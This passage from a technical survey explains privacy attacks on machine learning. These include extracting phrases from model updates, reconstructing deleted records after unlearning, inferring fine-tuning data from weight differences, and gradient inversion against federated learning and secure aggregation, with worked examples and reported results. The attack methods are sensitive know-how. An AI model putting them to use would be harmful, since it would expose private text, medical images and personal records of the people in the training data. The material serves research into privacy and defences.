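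Suppose the old version gives the three words of a phrase the probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1, and the new version gives them 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. The score is 0 + 0.48 + 0.8 = 1.28, out of a maximum of 3. A relative variant divides each increase by the old probability, so it gives more weight to words that used to be unlikely. Here it equals 0 + 24 + 8 = 32. This variant is less sensitive to random differences between models that the developer trained separately.

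With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible five-token phrases, far too many to score. The attacker instead uses beam search, as in the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, but ranks the candidates by differential score. The attacker keeps the best 5,000 pairs of tokens, then the best 2,500 triples, and so on. They also run separate searches for groups of opening words, because otherwise most results begin the same way.

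To test the search, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues added invented phrases, called canaries, to the training text and retrained the model. One canary was "NASA used deadly carbon devices". The search could recover a canary that made up only 0.0001 per cent of the text. Canaries made of rare words were the easiest to find, while those that began with common words had to appear much more often to be found.

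The next experiment used real text. The old version was trained on Reddit comments, and the new one on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup on Middle East politics. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurs six times in the messages and never in the comments. When the attacker supplied the word "Turkey", a search using both versions ranked the phrase second. The same search using only the new version didn't return it in the top 10,000, and the attacker had to supply "Turkey searched an" to get it into the top 100.

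Other phrases needed longer prompts. "Israel allows freedom of religion", which occurs three times, didn't appear until the attacker supplied two words, and it ranked first only after four. "Israel sealed off the occupied lands" reached the top three only after the attacker supplied five of its six words. Common words such as "the" are about as likely in both versions, so they add little to the score, and the search tends to drop a phrase when it reaches one.

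Without a prompt, the search mostly revealed what the new data were about. After an update with hockey messages, it returned "Minnesota North Stars playoff". After the Middle East update, it returned "Center for Policy Research", which appears 93 times in the messages, but also "Arab governments invaded Turkey", which appears nowhere in them. The attacker has no gradient to check a candidate against, so they can't tell whether it is quoted from the messages or merely plausible. This makes an update's topic much easier to establish than any one person's words.

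Adding public text to the update didn't hide the private text. For a canary that accounted for one token in 100,000, the score was 3.04 whether the developer retrained with no extra public text or with an amount equal to the original data. Training on more public text after the private text worked better. When the developer continued training the old version on the canary and then on another batch of public data, and released only the final version, the score fell from 3.27 to 0.26.

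More recent methods subtract log probabilities instead. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses this difference to steer a model's writing towards its fine-tuning data, and recovers passages word for word from models fine-tuned on a narrow body of text. The attacker needs both versions' output scores but not their weights.

### When deletion exposes the person

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues concluded that deleting a person's data can expose it to an attacker who has the versions of the model released before and after the deletion. The training data of the two versions differs only in that person's data, so the attacker only has to swap the versions in the search and look for text that became less likely. Retraining from scratch, the most thorough form of deletion, doesn't prevent this, because the attack relies on the new version not having been trained on that data.

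Later researchers confirmed the risk. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) used the change in a classifier's outputs to infer whether a given record had been deleted, and in several cases did better than a standard membership test on the original model. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) studied nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store the training examples and give each input the label of the closest one. An attacker who queries such a model before and after a deletion can recover the deleted example completely.

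Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that linear regression has the same problem when the attacker can read the parameters. Suppose the courier firm now fits its formula by least squares to four deliveries of 1, 2, 3 and 4 km that took 3, 5, 7 and 19 minutes. The best fit is 5 minutes per kilometre minus 4. The customer whose delivery took 19 minutes asks the firm to delete it, and refitting the formula to the other three gives 2 minutes per kilometre plus 1. The parameters have changed by (3, −5), old minus new. Dividing the first change by the second, as with a single SGD step, gives −0.6 km, which is impossible because a distance can't be negative.

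The fit balances all the deliveries against one another, so the attacker has to undo this balancing first. Let $\beta^+$ be the parameters with the record $x$, $\beta^-$ those without it, and $C$ a table of the sums of products of the input features over all the data. Then

$$C(\beta^+-\beta^-)=\alpha\,x,$$

where the number $\alpha$ is the new model's error on the deleted record. For the four deliveries, the first row of $C$ holds the sum of the squared distances and the sum of the distances, (30, 10), and the second holds the sum of the distances and the number of deliveries, (10, 4). Multiplying by (3, −5) gives (40, 10). The ratio is 4, the distance of the deleted delivery in kilometres. The new formula predicts 9 minutes for it and is 10 minutes too low, so the delivery took 19.

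A real attacker doesn't have $C$, because it depends on the private data, so Bertran and colleagues estimated it from public records of the same kind. On census incomes from three American states, they recovered the deleted records almost perfectly, while a strong membership test on one version of the model did little better than guessing. Deleting a record can therefore expose all of it, even when a single version of the model reveals almost nothing about which records it was trained on.

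For other models, they multiply the weight difference by an estimate of the loss's curvature. This gives approximately the gradient of the deleted record, apart from the sign, so the problem becomes gradient inversion again. From classifiers trained on fixed random features of CIFAR-10 photos, they rebuilt pictures that resemble the deleted ones. These classifiers were simple, with about 50 per cent accuracy, and only one record changed between the versions. If a company processes many deletions at once, the difference combines the effects of all the deleted records.

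Language models leak deleted text too. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two models, removed a tenth of the data, and fine-tuned the original models again without it. The attacker knows the beginning of a deleted passage and continues it one token at a time, using

$$\log q=\log p_{\text{new}}+w\,(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log p_{\text{new}}),$$

where $w$ is greater than 1 and exaggerates the difference between the versions. For instance, a patient's record continues with "psoriasis". The old model gives "psoriasis" a probability of 0.3 and "eczema" 0.4, and the new model gives them 0.1 and 0.4. On its own, the old model would continue with "eczema". With $w=2$, the scores are 0.3²/0.1 = 0.9 for "psoriasis" and 0.4²/0.4 = 0.4 for "eczema", and the attacker gets the right word. The attacker also ignores tokens that the old model considers extremely unlikely,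 since the subtraction can inflate them.

The table shows how often the attacker recovered the rest of a deleted passage exactly.

| Deleted text | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news, Phi-1.5 model | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news, Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 model | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
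| Synthetic patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The old version already exposed the people in these data, and the new one exposed them further, though by less when the old version had memorised more. The attacker started with considerable knowledge, including half of each news sentence. The best $w$ was 2.0 for one model and 1.4 for the other, and an attacker wouldn't know it in advance. Adding unrelated text to the new training run, up to ten times as much as the developer had deleted, reduced the attack's success rate only slightly.

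Deletion can also affect people whose records remain in the training data. The person who requested it may have used both versions of the model, and *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that comparing them makes it easier to infer whose records remain. Developers sometimes adjust the old model to remove a record's influence instead of retraining, and *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) recovered features and labels of deleted data in that case too.

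### Public texts that stand in for the private ones

Many companies publish the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version but keep the fine-tuning data secret. Anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other, although the difference combines all the updates from the fine-tuning run. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to choose texts from a large public collection. Its method, SELECT, looks for texts that would have moved the base model toward the fine-tuned one.

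The courier model gives an example of such a search. The private delivery of 3 km in 10 minutes moved the parameters by (0.18, 0.06). The attacker has two public deliveries. Training on the first, 2 km in 8 minutes, would move the parameters by (0.12, 0.06), a similar direction. Training on the second, 1 km in 2 minutes, would move them by (−0.02, −0.02), the opposite direction. SELECT would choose the first, which isn't the private delivery but is also one for which the model's prediction is too low.

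With language models, the attacker has the fine-tuned model label the public texts. Because a text's gradient changes during training, they compute each text's last-layer gradient at several points on the straight line between the two models' weights and compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers. They then pick texts one at a time so that the sum of the gradients fits the difference between the two models' weights. Taking the texts with the best individual fit produces near-duplicates, and a model trained on those did worse than one trained on random texts.

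In the main experiment, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 stories from AG News, a collection of news stories sorted into four topics. SELECT chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. A model trained on these passages reached 80 per cent accuracy on the news task, compared with 65 per cent for randomly chosen passages and 88 per cent for the true data. The gap between SELECT's passages and the true data was larger on other tasks. On film reviews, accuracy was 64 per cent with SELECT's passages, 55 per cent with random ones and 81 per cent with the true data. On a task with 14 classes, the figures were 60, 40 and 88 per cent.

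None of the chosen passages could have been a private text, because the private texts were news stories and the pool was Wikipedia. The passages also did not closely resemble the private data. On a measure of distance between two sets of texts, SELECT's passages scored 1.07 and random passages 1.11, while 1,000 of the true stories would have scored 0.685. The accuracy came partly from passages that were useful substitutes for the private texts and partly from the fine-tuned model's labels, since randomly chosen passages with those labels gave 65 per cent.

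If the private data had already leaked into the public pool, the method could point an attacker to individual texts that were probably in the training set. Morris and colleagues mixed true training texts into the pool, in shares from about 10 to about 90 per cent, and the selection got closer to the true data as the share rose. They conclude that an adversary may be able to locate true fine-tuning data this way.

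### What the fine-tuning data were about

Other comparisons of a base model and its fine-tune aim only to describe the dataset as a whole. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) feeds both models random text and subtracts one model's internal activations from the other's. The differences on the first few tokens often reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text is unrelated to it. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the models' outputs instead. It measures how much more strongly the fine-tuned model favours each token than the base model does, averages this over many contexts, and ranks the tokens to show what the fine-tuning was for.

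Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate the proportions of several kinds of data in a developer's fine-tuning mixture. The attacker knows the kinds and has a few examples of each. Like SELECT, the method creates intermediate models between the base and the fine-tune. At each of 15 points, it measures how strongly the examples of each kind would push the model towards the fine-tuned version, and a small neural network turns these measurements into proportions. To train that network, the attacker fine-tunes the base model many times on mixtures of their own.

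The tests used small models and treated the classes of four text collections as the kinds of data. On BERT, the estimated shares were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 points for assuming equal shares. On GPT-2, the average error was 10.4 points. A simpler method, which counts how many examples of each kind the fine-tuned model predicts better than the base model does, had average errors of 6.3 points on BERT and 14.1 on GPT-2. It was still more accurate on two of the four collections for each model, but Huang and colleagues had set its threshold to maximise its accuracy, which an attacker couldn't do without knowing the true shares.

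Estimates based on the straight line between the two models were more accurate than those based on the real intermediate snapshots, which had an error of 7.4 points on BERT and 12.1 on GPT-2. Huang and colleagues attribute this to noise in real training runs. They leave open whether the method works on large language models, which developers usually fine-tune in several stages with different objectives.

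## Do the attacks work under ordinary training conditions?

Many of the image experiments described so far made the attacker's task easier. The client held few images, took a single step or started from an untrained model, and the attacker often knew the labels. Researchers disagree widely about how dangerous the attacks are without this help, as three papers at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 show. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reviewed the literature and counted these attacks among the most critical threats to federated learning. (SoK, short for "systematisation of knowledge", is a security research term for a paper that organises a field's results.) Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, ran the attacks themselves and called them "notably constrained, fragile,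 and easily defensible". Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, built a stronger attack and reconstructed medical images under conditions taken from published federated projects and industrial software.

Some experiments already supported the sceptics. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, ran nine attacks in simulated federated training with 10 or 100 clients and batches of 10 or 50. In an easy set-up, where 100 clients each held about 500 CIFAR-10 images, the 2019 search by Zhu, Liu and Han returned pictures that were hard to recognise. The best performer, Robbing the Fed, still recovered good images, but it needs the server to insert an extra layer into the model, which made the model learn worse. The test also put the 2019 search at a disadvantage, because the search looked for only 10 images, the size of one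 batch, although the client had trained on several hundred before sending its update.

### What counts as a recovered image

Part of the dispute is about scoring. Du and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares the features a trained neural network extracts from two images. Identical images score 0, and Du and colleagues treat any score above 0.1 as a complete failure. Fan and colleagues mostly used PSNR. They call 15 to 20 dB a high risk, because an attacker can tell what most of the images show, and 10 to 15 dB a medium risk, because an attacker can tell what only a few of them show. A plain grey square scores about 12 dB against small photos, so the medium range includes results that reveal nothing.

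In a test on microscope images of lung and colon tissue, where each client took 12 steps on batches of 16, the reconstructions by Fan and colleagues had an average LPIPS of 0.34, more than three times the limit that Du and colleagues set. But three volunteers judged that 20.4 per cent of the reconstructions clearly showed the same thing as the original, compared with 0.35 per cent for an older attack. A poor average can hide a minority of good reconstructions, which are the ones that cause harm.

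The volunteers' figure is probably too high, though, because some pairs may look alike by coincidence. Fan and colleagues picked the most similar reconstruction for each original, and an update of this size combines 192 images from a collection with only five kinds of tissue. A comparison with real tissue images from other clients would have shown how many pairs look alike by coincidence.

### Why the older searches failed

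If a search returns noise, either the gradient doesn't determine the image or the search is bad at finding it. Fan and colleagues tested this with single images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. An older search stopped improving at 10 to 11 dB, with a gradient about 0.15 to 0.2 away from the real one. They then added random noise to the real images. Even when the noise shifted pixels by 16 of 255 brightness levels, the gradients moved by less than 0.1. A noisy but recognisable copy of the image therefore fitted the gradient better than the search result did. The search had stopped before it found any image that fitted, rather than finding a different image with the same gradient. Restarting it, or temporarily taking larger steps, didn't help.

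Their own attack, FedLeak, changes the search in two ways. It compares only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, because the small ones mostly add noise. It also measures the slope twice at each step, at the candidate image and a short distance away, and moves by a blend of the two. Slopes that point in opposite directions partly cancel, which shortens the step and keeps the search from overshooting. The server follows the protocol and has no image generator.

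The table shows PSNR in decibels after one local step for a ten-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. The "older" columns give the best of the earlier attacks in the same test.

| Images | Batch of 16, older | Batch of 16, FedLeak | Batch of 64, older | Batch of 64, FedLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos, 32 × 32 | 11.3 | 23.1 | 10.0 | 19.8 |
| ImageNet photos | 16.3 | 20.1 | 13.0 | 19.0 |
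| Skin lesions, 224 × 224 | 14.5 | 23.4 | 11.5 | 22.2 |
| Lung and colon tissue, 224 × 224 | 11.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 16.1 |

### Batch size and resolution

Larger batches and larger images give the attack more unknowns to recover from a gradient of the same length. Du and colleagues ran four attacks on batches of 1 to 100 images at resolutions from 32 × 32 to 512 × 512. The attacks worked well below about 64 × 64 pixels and 30 images and poorly above that. Du and colleagues also proved that when a batch has more pixel values than the model has parameters, at least one other batch gives exactly the same gradient, and they expect the practical limit to be much lower.

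Fan and colleagues reply that models usually have far more parameters than a batch has pixels. Their ResNet has 4.9 million parameters, about 48 times the number of pixels in 128 handwritten digits. But their tests also include batches of 64 colour images at 224 × 224, which have 9.6 million pixel values, about twice the number of parameters. FedLeak still scored 16 to 22 dB on such batches of medical images, probably because it favours smooth images, which rules out most of the alternatives.

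So attacks are no longer limited to batches of about 30 images, but large batches still offer some protection. The quality of FedLeak's reconstructions fell by 1 to 3.6 dB when the batch grew from 16 to 64 images, and the attack failed when the server had only the sum of three clients' updates, which together covered 576 images. Peeling has since recovered nearly all of a batch of 128 ImageNet photos, though only from an untrained network with a fully connected first layer.

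Resolution matters less than the earlier experiments suggested. FedLeak scored about the same on 224 × 224 skin images as on 32 × 32 photos. The tissue images, which are full of fine structure, were much harder to reconstruct. When Fan and colleagues sorted them by how much neighbouring pixels differ, the simplest fifth scored 19.6 dB and the most complex fifth scored 16.1 dB.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the attack recovered the private part of the picture. Du and colleagues attacked ImageNet photos of clocks and recovered the outline of the clock but not the time. In other photos they recovered the background but no legible text or numbers. Such an attack might reveal little from a photographed letter but still show the shape and colour of a skin lesion.

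Studies conflict on whether repeated labels make images harder to reconstruct. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Guo and colleagues, reconstructions from a batch of four images scored 22.0 dB when all the labels differed and 14.0 dB when they were all the same. In the same-label batch, the gradient of one image pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the whole batch, with a cosine of 0.95. Fan and colleagues found a small opposite effect. Reconstructions scored 18.8 dB for clients with a single class of tissue and 17.7 dB for clients with all five. Their attack may separate similar images better, or the closest-match scoring may favour clients whose images all look alike.

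### The stage of training

Du and colleagues trained nine image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 100 federated rounds and attacked the model in every round. For VGG-11, a plain 11-layer network, the score started high but stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. They concluded that the attacks work only early in training. They argue that in an untrained model, a slightly different image gives a slightly different gradient, so the search can approach the original image gradually. As the model learns, small changes in the image cause abrupt changes in the gradient, and the search gets stuck. Guo and colleagues instead attribute the failure to different images' gradients becoming more similar.

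Fan and colleagues found the same effect, but it was much smaller. With batches of 32 tissue images, FedLeak scored 19.6 dB on a randomly initialised model and 17.7 dB on the pre-trained one. They attacked every 2,000 rounds up to round 10,000 and saw negligible differences after the first few rounds. The word "exclusively" is therefore wrong for images, and it was never true of text. The text attacks in the previous sections mostly target trained language models, and they check candidate words against the gradient instead of relying on a smooth slope.

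Early rounds are still the most exposed, and most projects go through them. About 70 per cent of the federated projects surveyed by Fan and colleagues started from random parameters. In *Cracking Federated Privacy* (USENIX Security 2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues report that earlier attacks work less well when these starting parameters vary. They attribute this mainly to changes in the number of zero entries in the gradient, and designed an attack to withstand those changes.

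Training can make an attack more effective if the server alters the model's parameters. Guo and colleagues tested an attack called Fishing, in which the server lowers the model's confidence in one class so that a single image from that class dominates the batch's gradient. It worked better on trained models than on untrained ones, perhaps because trained models extract more distinctive features.

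### Local steps

Recovery is harder when a client takes several local steps, because the update covers more images and adds up gradients computed at parameters the server never received. Du and colleagues isolated the second effect by having a client train on the same four CIFAR-10 images at every step. The pixel search's LPIPS was 0.019 after one step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. When the client trained on ten different batches of four images, the LPIPS was about 0.14, whether or not the attacker knew the batch size.

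They also proved that the error builds up as steps are added. But the proof applies to an attacker who treats the whole change as one gradient, which newer attacks, such as the one by Baglin and colleagues, don't do.

Guo and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to know the client's training settings. They attacked CIFAR-100 clients that made one, two or five passes over their data. An attacker who knew the learning rate, batch size and number of passes, and could therefore replay the training, scored 11.5 to 15.2 dB. An attacker who ignored the local steps scored 10.5 to 11.6 dB. Guo and colleagues concluded that FedAvg itself resists this kind of attack.

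In the tissue test by Fan and colleagues, FedLeak's score fell from 18.4 dB after one step to 16.7 after two, 15.6 after four, 14.3 after eight and 13.6 after twelve. Most of the early decline comes from the number of images. Four steps on batches of 16 cover 64 images and scored 15.6 dB, while a single step on a batch of 64 scored 16.1, so hiding the parameters between steps lowered the score by only about half a decibel. The learning rate was 0.0001, which probably kept the parameters close to where they started. A client that trains with a higher learning rate would be better protected.

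The two sides also disagree about how many steps are ordinary. Du and colleagues say that clients typically hold thousands of examples or more, which would mean far more than the ten updates they tested. Fan and colleagues found that the most common choices in practice are a single step and one pass over the local data, which is about 12 steps with their 200 images per client. Real cases include both phones on which people type thousands of words and hospitals that share every gradient, so no single number of steps is ordinary.

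The sceptics' finding still holds for clients that train for dozens or hundreds of steps on many images. Even FedLeak fell to 13.6 dB after 12 steps. In the same test, going from one step to 12 also lowered the model's accuracy from about 90 to about 85 per cent. The finding doesn't hold for text, where some attacks hardly weaken after many local steps if the learning rate is low.

### Architecture

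Guo and colleagues found that more complicated networks were harder to attack. Their search did worse on a single image with the 50-layer ResNet than on a batch of 64 images with the 18-layer version. They say this is because the search is more likely to get stuck in a poor solution when the network is complicated, and they recommend complicated networks as a defence.

Fan and colleagues found the opposite, with FedLeak recovering images better from larger networks. On batches of 64 tissue images, it scored 16.1 dB with 10 layers, 16.9 dB with 18 layers and 18.0 dB with 34 layers. Making the 10-layer network five times wider raised its score to 18.2 dB. A larger network gives the attacker more equations about the same images, and an attacker with a good enough search can use them. A bigger model therefore protects clients only from the weaker attack.

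An experiment by Du and colleagues supports the same conclusion, although they are on the sceptical side. They attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier made of blocks that apply filters of several sizes side by side. When they used the full gradient, the attack failed by their standard, with an LPIPS of 0.205. When they used only the gradient of the first block, which holds 2.27 per cent of the parameters, the attack succeeded and recovered a better picture, with an LPIPS of 0.088. The full gradient contained everything the first block's gradient did, so the failure doesn't show how much the full gradient revealed.

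The model's architecture also affects how well the attacks work. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer, help attackers because they give the gradient more paths back to the image. In two ResNets, cutting any one skip connection raised the LPIPS above 0.1. In a small convolutional network, shrinking the filters from 3 × 3 to 1 × 1 raised it from 0.004 to 0.151, and removing the layers that keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood lowered it to zero. Vision transformers resisted FedLeak better than convolutional networks, with reconstructions at 15.6 dB for batches of 32. However, Badiya and colleagues have since shown that a server can make these models leak much more by prescribing trainable positional embeddings.

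### What the attacker knows

Du and colleagues rank attackers' assumptions by how hard they are to meet in practice. The easiest are that the attacker knows the update, the model, and the size and number of the images. Knowledge of general facts, such as the smoothness of natural photos, comes next. Data similar to the client's, the client's training settings and the running averages of batch-normalisation layers are harder to get. The hardest assumption to meet is that the server alters the model.

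The server may well know the training settings. Du and colleagues say that it typically can't see them, but Fan and colleagues count the learning rate and batch size as part of the basic protocol, which makes sense if the server hands out the training program. The server is more likely to lack the batch-normalisation averages, since a client can keep them private or use a model without them. Yin and colleagues relied on these averages in 2021 to reconstruct large images, but FedLeak doesn't use them. It estimates the labels from the last layer's gradient and corrects them during the search.

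Some attacks that use an image generator hardly depend on the update. Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise and ran an attack that searches over a generator's codes. Given the right label, the attack still produced convincing pictures of the right kind of object. Another attack, which adjusts the generator's parameters, worked only on networks whose neurons use the sigmoid, a function few current models use. Most inputs to these neurons lay between −2 and 2, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line and therefore easy to invert. Du and colleagues found that a generator trained on ordinary photos did badly on unfamiliar images, such as a cartoon guitar.

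A server that alters the model can escape most of these limits. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Robbing the Fed added 1,000 neurons to the model and recovered 60 or 61 images from a batch of 64, both on small photos and on ImageNet. Both Guo's and Du's groups consider this impractical because clients could notice the change. Clients therefore have a reason to inspect the models they receive, because the chance of noticing a change doesn't protect those that never check.

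### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A successful reconstruction proves that an update contained the image, but a failed one shows only that a particular search didn't find it within its budget. The limit of 30 images, the safety of trained models and the protection from complicated networks, all reported above, turned out to depend on the search method. Running the old attacks for longer wouldn't have revealed this, since Fan and colleagues found that those attacks stop improving after 1,000 to 2,000 iterations. FedLeak needed about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

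A lack of successful attacks can be misleading, as with tabular data. According to Diana and colleagues, tabular data seems to leak less partly because it is hard to judge a rebuilt row of figures by eye, and they designed their verifiable attack to challenge that impression.

Average scores have a similar weakness. Attacks such as peeling expose unusual images first, so the clients who hold them can have data leaked even when the average score is low. A server that has kept a client's updates can also run attacks on them that are developed later, and the client can't take the updates back.

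## Hiding or altering individual updates

Most of the attacks described so far start from one client's update. A server needs only the sum of the updates to train a model, so Google's researchers designed secure aggregation, which gives the server that sum without revealing the individual updates. Other defences let the server see each update, but the client removes or distorts some of its numbers before sending it.

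### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol in which each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server doesn't know. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

Suppose three clients hold the values 4, 7 and 1. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 5, clients 1 and 3 share −2, and clients 2 and 3 share 3. In each pair, the client with the lower number adds the mask and the other subtracts it. Client 1 uploads 4 + 5 − 2 = 7, client 2 uploads 7 − 5 + 3 = 5, and client 3 uploads 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. The server adds 7, 5 and 0 and gets 12, the sum of the original values. In the real protocol, the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, and each mask is equally likely to be any number below the limit. Each upload is then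 also equally likely to be any number below the limit, whatever the client's value, so the server learns only the sum.

A real update has a value for every parameter, and each value needs a mask. Each pair of clients exchanges public keys through the server and uses them to derive a secret seed, which a generator expands into a mask for every parameter.

Phones often lose their connection partway through a round. If client 3 disappears before uploading, the server receives 7 and 5, which add up to 12 instead of 11, because the masks the other two clients share with client 3, −2 and 3, no longer cancel and add 1 to the total. To allow for this, every client splits the secret key that generates its masks into pieces at the start and gives one to each of the others. A large enough group can rebuild the key from its pieces, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The server can then collect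 the pieces of client 3's key from the other clients, rebuild the masks and remove them from the total.

This repair can expose the value of a client that was only slow. If client 3's upload of 0 arrives after the server has rebuilt that client's masks, the server can read the value 1. A dishonest server could also read a client's value by falsely claiming that the client had dropped out. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own, which it also splits into pieces. Honest clients will give the server their pieces of a client's key or of its second mask, but never both. The server needs the second mask of every client whose upload arrived and the key of every client that disappeared. A late upload stays hidden because the server has that client's key but not its second mask.

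The protocol typically less than doubles the data a phone transfers. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values, each client transfers 1.73 times as much as it would without protection. Dropouts mostly add work for the server. With 500 clients and 100,000 values each, the server's computation took 2 seconds when everyone stayed and 143 seconds when 30 per cent dropped out after setting up their masks. Each client's work grows in proportion to the number of clients, since it sets up a mask with every other one. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a later protocol in which that work grows far more slowly.

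The security proof covers a server that colludes with some of the clients. It shows that a program given only the colluders' values and the sum of everyone else's could generate messages that nobody can feasibly distinguish from those the colluders receive. The real messages therefore give the colluders no usable information beyond that sum. The number of clients in the sum depends on a threshold, which is the number of clients that must stay until the end. If the server acts alone, a threshold of more than half the clients is enough. If almost a third of the clients may collude with the server, the threshold must exceed two thirds, and the sum then includes at least a third of the clients.

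The proof also requires a trusted directory of the clients' keys if the server may break the rules. Without one, the server could impersonate all of a client's partners and learn all of that client's masks. The proof covers only privacy, and a client can still spoil the sum by sending false values.

### What the sum still contains

The server uses the sum to compute the next snapshot, which it then broadcasts. Anyone with the snapshots from before and after the round can recover the sum by the same subtraction that undoes an SGD step. Secure aggregation therefore hides each client's update but not the sum of the updates.

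A language model's update reveals which words a client typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) explain in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that when updates are securely aggregated, the result shows the server that one or more clients typed a given word, but not which clients. This protects people who typed a common word, but does little for someone who typed their own surname and street. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered a text of this kind from a pooled update.

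In other cases, the protection depends on how many examples the sum mixes. FedLeak failed on the sum of three clients' updates, but sums that mix fewer examples are less safe. If four clients each take one gradient step on 32 photos, the average of their updates equals the gradient of a single batch of 128, and peeling can separate the photos in such a batch if the network is untrained and its first layer is fully connected. The protocol might still interfere with the attack, because it requires clients to round their values to whole numbers, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi ran their attack in 64-bit arithmetic.

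Membership inference can also work on a sum of updates. The word-list check of Melis and colleagues needs only the list of changed rows, so secure aggregation wouldn't prevent it, but its positive results become less reliable as the sum covers more text.

Comparing sums from several rounds can also reveal an individual client's update. If clients 1 and 2 take part in one round and all three take part in the next with unchanged values, the server gets 11 and then 12, and the difference is client 3's value. Gradient Disaggregation, a 2021 attack by Lam and colleagues, extends this to many clients. The survey *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The attacker writes the sums from all the rounds as the product of two tables, one recording who took part in which round and the other holding each client's update. Usage statistics from the devices tell the attacker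 how often each client took part, which helps fill in the first table. The equation treats a client's update as the same in every round, which is at best roughly true. In 2023, So and colleagues proposed a defence that restricts which combinations of clients may take part, so that no difference between sums isolates one client.

### Overlapping sums in networks without a server

Decentralised federated learning has no server. Each participant exchanges models with its neighbours in a network and averages what it receives. If the neighbours use secure aggregation, a participant learns only the weighted average of the models in its neighbourhood. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, September 2026) showed that colluding participants can sometimes undo this protection by comparing their averages.

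Suppose three honest participants hold the values 4, 7 and 1, and each of three colluders has a different pair of them as neighbours. If the colluders see sums instead of averages, they get 11, 8 and 5. These add up to 24, which counts every value twice, so the three values total 12. Subtracting each pair's sum from 12 gives the individual values 1, 4 and 7. A colluder with only one honest neighbour can recover that neighbour's value on its own by subtracting the contributions it already knows.

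In the actual attack, the colluders don't know how much weight each average gives to each neighbour. But the same weights apply to every parameter, so the colluders have thousands of equations with the same few unknowns. The weights are also simple fractions, which become small whole numbers after scaling. Cryptographers use lattice reduction to find small whole-number solutions to such equations. It also returns false solutions, and the colluders can rule out some of these if they know who is connected to whom.

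Yu and colleagues tested this on random networks. With 10 participants, 6 of them colluding, the list of possible solutions contained all the true ones in 98 per cent of trials, but it had about 1,500 entries on average. With 8 colluders, the list always contained the true solutions and had about 18 entries. With 20 participants and 14 colluders, the attack succeeded in 72 per cent of trials. Once the colluders had the right weights, they could calculate the honest participants' updates exactly and run an ordinary gradient inversion attack on those updates. On short social-media messages, this recovered one, "Where are all the banana slugs?", word for word and garbled another.

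The attack requires at least as many colluders as honest participants in the part of the network under attack, which is a strong assumption. It recovers exact updates only in the first round, when all participants start from the same known model. In later rounds, the colluders recover the honest participants' models but not the changes they made. If every participant is connected to every other with equal weights, all the colluders see the same average, so they learn nothing by comparing what they see.

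Yu and colleagues also tried adding noise. When participants add noise to their own updates, the colluders can still separate the updates, but the ones they recover are noisy. Adding noise to the average made the exact attack fail. A noise-tolerant version still found between 25 and 50 per cent of the true weights, which wasn't enough to finish the reconstruction.

### A server that sends altered models

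Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, but the server still chooses the model that clients use to compute their updates. If the server altered the model so that clients 1 and 3 uploaded zeros, the sum would be client 2's value, 7, even though the protocol had worked as designed.

Shi and colleagues describe several ways a server can make one client's data stand out. It can give different clients different models, so that part of the sum depends on only one of them. It can alter the parameters so that a single example dominates the gradient, or add a layer that separates the examples. It can also fill a round with devices it controls and subtract their known contributions. The proof doesn't cover this last case if the fake devices outnumber the colluders the threshold allows.

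Attacks that recover large batches have usually added or enlarged a layer, which clients could notice in the model's design. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the parameters. Roughly, the altered parameters make different images activate different neurons in an existing fully connected layer, so the update reveals that layer's inputs for each image. The attacker then reconstructs the pixels from these inputs using the fact that natural images compress well, which rules out most of the pictures that would otherwise fit.

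The average PSNR on ImageNet photos was 105 dB with batches of 32, practically a perfect copy, and 42 dB with batches of 256. FedLeak, whose server doesn't alter anything, scored 19 dB with batches of 32. To get round secure aggregation, the server also sent each of ten clients a different model. The attack then averaged 54 dB in rounds covering 320 images and 52 dB with 640. These tests used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Gong and colleagues calculate that their bound on the error would stay about the same in deeper networks, but this is weaker evidence than a test on one.

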